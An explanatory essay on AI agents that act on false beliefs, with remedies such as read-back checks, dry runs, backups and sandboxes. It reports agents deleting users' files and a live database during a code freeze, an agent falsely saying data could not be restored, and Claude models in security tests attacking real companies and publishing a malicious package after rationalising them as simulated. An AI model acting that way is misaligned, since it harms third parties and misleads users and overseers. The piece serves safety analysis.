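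The guidance's table of transitions is too optimistic about systems that switch off their autonomous functions outside the ODM. It rates this transition as "should be safe" without the condition that somebody has successfully taken control. The table does include that condition for a system that switches off on leaving the ODM, and it is at least as necessary when the system is already outside. For example, if a ship's autopilot disengages in a narrow channel before the crew is ready, nobody is steering the ship.

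A planned handover can work if the system recognises the boundary early enough, for example 2 kilometres before a car's motorway section ends. A flash flood comes without such warning, so the car has to act safely on its own until a person is ready to drive.

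## Software agents that misjudge their environment

A program that manages files or books meetings can also do damage by acting on a false belief. Many such agents use a language model, a neural network that generates text, to choose their actions. The model writes a request to use a *tool*, such as a command line, a calendar or a web browser. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the *context*, the text from which the model generates its next step.

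The real state is whatever is on the disk, in the database or at the other end of the network connection. Part of the belief state is written in the context, such as a line confirming that a folder exists. The rest comes from training, which leads the model to expect, for example, that a command to create a folder usually works. A line in the context doesn't change when the disk does, so the model can't tell from the line alone whether it is still true.

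### Missing results and wrong expectations

Sometimes the model never receives the result it needs. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one developer reports coding tools that didn't show the model that a command had failed, or cut the command's output so short that it was useless. Another describes an agent that couldn't read the output of its own tests. The tests had passed, but the agent assumed its code was wrong and kept trying simpler versions, which wasted time but did no other harm.

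A false belief about which steps are complete can do more damage. A third developer gave an agent a to-do list with one item, writing some database code, already ticked off. The agent redid the item, and began by deleting the existing files. All three accounts are unverified anecdotes.

The model can also be wrong about the machine. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that an agent wrote a renaming script for bash, a program that runs typed commands, but the script ran in zsh, a similar program. The two programs store the result of a text search under different names. A bash script running in zsh may therefore find no result and give every file the same new name, so that each file overwrites the last. This would explain the loss of the files, though the report is one user's account.

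A similar confusion led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to delete some users' home folders. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of "a handful of reports" about the coding tool Codex. The model tried to change the setting that tells programs where the home folder is, to point it to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The change may have applied to only one command. A later clean-up command would then have referred to the real folder, even though the model's context still contained the line that changed the setting.

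### The Gemini CLI file loss

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* concerns Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that it had permanently deleted his files. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives a sequence of events based on the transcript, and the Hacker News thread quotes parts of Gupta's own post, which Vanlightly says is no longer online. Together they give these steps:

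1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new folder.
2. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, so it tried another approach.
3. It issued a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
4. It issued commands to move the files into the folder, which did not exist.
5. It listed the original folder, saw no files and declared this stage of the work complete.
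6. Gupta noticed that the files had gone and asked the agent to undo the move, but it couldn't find them.

It is unclear what happened to the files in step 4. Gupta wrote that Windows gave each file the name of the missing folder, so each one overwrote the one before. He warned, however, that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the analysis with the help of AI. One commenter replied that Windows rejects such a command with an error message. Another wrote that Windows creates the missing folder, and suspected that the agent had later searched for it in the wrong place. If so, the files may have survived. The evidence that the agent held a false belief about where the files were is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how they disappeared.

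The agent did check its work, but it chose a check that couldn't reveal this error:

| What the move commands did | Original folder | New folder |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the files | Empty | Holds all the files |
| Made the files overwrite one another | Empty | Does not exist |
| Failed | Still holds the files | Does not exist |

An empty original folder rules out only the last row. Under Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under two explanations does not change their relative probability, so listing the original folder gave the agent no reason to prefer the first row to the second. Listing the new folder would have distinguished them.

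### When the state changes after the check

An agent can also check the right information but act after it has changed. For example, it might see that three o'clock is free on a calendar and book a meeting, even though a colleague has taken the slot in the meantime. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. It is similar to the delay in a car's world model, except that an attacker may also change the state deliberately.

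Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how often an agent's tasks allow such a change. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test collection covering banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed tasks designed for a different kind of attack and tasks that needed only one tool call, which left 66. They classed a task as potentially vulnerable if, in the correct sequence of tool calls, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. Of the 66 tasks, 56 met this standard. This figure counts opportunities for harm, since they did not change the state during the tasks to see what harm would follow.

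The researchers then tested three remedies, mainly with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 14 percent of the agent's vulnerable plans. The third remedy, fusing two calls into one operation, cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks.

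With all three remedies, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 percent to 8, a difference of about three tasks. The starting figure is surprisingly low, since the researchers had found by hand that 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. The 12 percent may include only the cases the monitor detected, because 14 percent of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12 percent of 66. If so, the real share of vulnerable runs would be much higher both before and after the remedies.

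The shorter delay is still useful. If the calendar changes at random about once an hour, the chance of a change during a gap of 1.77 seconds is about 0.05 percent. When Lilienthal and Hong combined all the remedies, the gap averaged 0.08 seconds, which lowers the chance to about 0.002 percent. But if the agent waits ten minutes for a person to approve the booking, the chance rises to about 15 percent. These estimates don't apply to an attacker who can time the change.

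Fusing calls saves time by skipping the model's reasoning between them, so an agent that reads an invoice and pays it in a single operation can't notice that the amount is absurd. A conditional action is a better design for such cases. The agent reads version 7 of the invoice, reasons for as long as it needs, and then submits a payment request that is valid only if the invoice is still version 7. If the invoice has changed, the payment system rejects the request and the agent has to read the invoice again.

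*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in older versions of the coding agent Claude Code that could make it run a project's code before the user had confirmed that the project was trustworthy. The developers have since fixed the flaw. The surrounding software had its steps in the wrong order, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the error.

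### Real companies taken for parts of an exercise

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments. In each test, the model had to find secret information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

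The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access. The models' written reasoning, as Anthropic reports it, gives a fairly clear picture of what they took their targets to be:

| Model | What it first took the target to be | How its assessment changed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The exercise's intended target | It recognised in all four runs that the company was real | It continued the attack |
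| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Part of the simulation | It considered that the internet might be real, then rejected the idea | It uploaded a malicious package to a real public software registry |
| An internal research model (one run) | Simulated machines | It realised that one machine had no connection with the exercise | It stopped |

In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real website and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. The registry in the Mythos 5 case was PyPI, which distributes Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

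The Mythos 5 run shows how a model can keep a false belief despite good evidence against it. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates and the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The certificates were genuine. The date was also poor evidence, because a model's training data is collected before its release, so the clock on any live system will show a later date. When real security scanners began to install the package, the model interpreted them as scripted parts of the exercise. Like the delivery robot's filter, which discarded correct satellite readings, the model discounted the observations that could have corrected its belief.

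How sure should a model be that its target is simulated before it goes on? The cost threshold from the junction applies here too. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacking a real company does 1,000 units of harm and that stopping an exercise needlessly costs 1. If p is the probability that the target is real, stopping is the better choice when

1,000p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > about 0.1 percent

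A model in a test could reasonably start below this threshold. Six breaches in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, although this undercounts the runs in which a model could have reached a live system. If the model then observes something 100 times as likely on a live system as in a simulation, the odds of a real target rise to about 1 in 235, or 0.4 percent. The model should then stop, even though it is still more than 99 percent sure that the target is simulated.

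Anthropic notes that designers of such tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a live system. They have a good reason for this, as a table in the style of the York method shows:

| Environment | Model believes | If it carries out the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | It does what the exercise asks |
| Test | Live | No harm, but the decision is reckless |
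| Live | Test | **Harm caused by a false belief** |
| Live | Live | **Harm to a target the model believes is real** |

If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there may not carry over to live systems. Evaluators therefore want tests that a model can't distinguish from the real world, partly to find the reckless decisions in the second row. But the harder the two are to distinguish, the more easily a model can mistake a live system for a test. Isolating the test machines solves this problem better than putting clues in the scenario, because an attack can't reach a real company if the machines have no route to the internet.

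Instructions about scope would also help. The tests did not limit where the models could look, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have prevented the incidents. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view fits the research model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well.

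Anthropic also cautiously suggests that newer models respond better. Three incidents can't establish this, because each model saw different evidence in a different scenario. The account is Anthropic's own, though the company was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

### Whether stated reasoning shows a belief

The main evidence for what the models believed is the text they wrote while working. This text is better evidence than an outsider's guess because it becomes part of the context and can influence later steps. The research model's run fits this view, since the model concluded that the target was real and then stopped. That timing would have been a coincidence if the statement had no connection to whatever controlled the model's actions.

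But a model can generate a reason that fits an action it was going to take anyway. This may have happened in the Mythos 5 run. The model had been trying to complete its task, and concluding that everything was simulated removed the objection to the method it had found. The model would have written the same text whether the false belief led to the upload or trying to complete the task led it to state that belief.

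Explanations written after a failure are weaker still. In its apology, Gemini wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", which was a guess about the cause. In the thread on frontpage, one developer argued that asking a model why it did something is pointless because it can only imitate a human answer. Another replied that the model can still read the log, often faster than a person can. A model can therefore help to find the command that failed, but its account of why it acted has no special authority.

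Experiments can provide better evidence. For example, researchers can repeat a scenario many times and compare the runs in which the model's output labels the scenario real with those in which it labels it a test. Suppose harmful actions occur in 40 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. The model's belief may have caused the difference. But some runs may also have happened to start with more careful reasoning, which could make the model both more likely to label the scenario a test and less likely to do harm.

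A stronger experiment changes one item in the context and leaves everything else alone, and its result doesn't depend on whether a language model has a mind. To test whether an agent is acting on the belief that a folder exists, researchers could replace the line reporting success with an error message. If the agent stops moving files, the line was controlling its actions. If it carries on, either it ignored the message or its assumption came from somewhere else, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

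Randomly telling the model that a system is live or simulated is a less conclusive test, because the model may not accept the statement. In the Anthropic incidents, the models accepted a false statement about internet access for most of each run, but in the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised the real company despite that statement.

### False beliefs and exceeded authority

An agent with an accurate picture of its environment can still do damage by doing something nobody allowed. One way to distinguish this from a misjudgment is to ask whether the user would have permitted the action if the agent's belief had been true. Gupta wanted his files in a new folder, so moving them would have been fine if the folder had existed. Deleting a temporary folder would also have been fine if Codex had deleted the right one.

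*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Vanlightly writes that the customer, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to touch anything. This case is different because a false belief about the database's contents would not have made the deletion acceptable. The agent would have needed a false belief about the instruction or about which database it was deleting.

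In the same incident, the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway and recovered his data.

Opus 4.7 at first mistook a real company for its assigned target, which was an error of fact. After it recognised the company as real, it reasoned in two of the four runs that the company must still be part of the exercise, which was a false belief about its authority. Anthropic later states generally that models which recognised a real system and continued did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. But its detailed account describes this reasoning in only two of the runs, so it is unclear what the model believed about its authority in the other two.

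Agents also take harmless actions outside the requested task, in up to 17.1 percent of cases according to measurements cited in Rashidi's survey of 39 papers. More accurate observations would not necessarily prevent these actions, because an agent may understand the files perfectly and still do more than the user asked. The remedy is to limit what the agent can do, for example by giving it read-only access to a database during a code freeze. Such a limit also reduces the harm from many false beliefs, so it is useful even when investigators can't determine whether an agent misunderstood its environment or exceeded its instructions.

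### Reading back, dry runs, undoing and asking

The simplest protection against a command that fails silently is to check the resulting state before relying on it. An agent moving 40 files could copy them to the new folder, confirm that all 40 are there with the same contents, and only then delete the originals. If the new folder didn't exist, the check would fail while the originals were still in place. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should compare the files and stop the process if the check fails, because a model working on the assumption that the command succeeded may misread the result.

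A *dry run* lists what a command would do without doing it. For the renaming script, it would have listed the 883 old names beside their new names, and a check could have stopped the script if any two new names were the same. The dry run must use the same program as the real run, because a dry run in bash could have produced a correct list even though the script would destroy the files in zsh.

Other remedies make errors reversible. Vanlightly recommends methods that databases use, such as recording each operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data and storing read-only backups. He argues that people or separate software may have to do the recovery, because an agent with a false picture of the files could make the damage worse. Backups also have to be stored where the agent cannot change or delete them. Several developers in the Hacker News thread rely on version control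 to undo mistakes, but another points out that an agent can delete the version history along with the rest of the project.

Saving copies of its environment need not slow an agent down much. Rashidi describes one system that saves and restores the environment in less than ten milliseconds by recording only what has changed. Another system reversed every failed operation in its developers' own tests. But restoring a disk doesn't undo effects elsewhere, such as an email that someone has already read. PyPI's security systems removed the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, but the package had already run on other people's computers.

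An agent can ask for confirmation before taking an action that nobody can undo. Suppose a deletion has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and a mistake would lose ten hours of work. The expected loss is six minutes, so a 30-second confirmation is worthwhile. If a backup reduces the loss from a mistake to two minutes, the expected loss is about one second, and asking wastes time. Reversible storage therefore lets designers save confirmations for the few steps that need them, which matters because people stop reading requests that appear constantly. One study in Rashidi's survey examined 290 public reports of misuse and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and approving its steps one after another.

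A request for approval must show what will actually happen, not just the agent's description of it. "Move the files to the new folder?" would have sounded harmless to Gupta because the question is based on the same false belief as the command. *The blast radius principle* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes three lines of deletions to tidy a software project. The first two name project files, but the third ends with the symbol for the user's entire home folder. A person skimming the list could easily approve it. A request that gave the full location and the number of files would make the mistake obvious. If approval takes several minutes, the software should also check the environment again before it acts.

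Blocking a list of dangerous commands is less reliable than restricting which files the agent can reach, because the agent can often cause the same effect by other means. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists in which between 69 and 98.6 percent could be bypassed, depending on the method. Restricting file access doesn't require predicting the agent's commands. Sottiaux found that the Codex deletions were most common when users had given the model full access without a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can change. In a sandbox containing only a copy of the project, the model could have made the same mistake without reaching the user's home folder.
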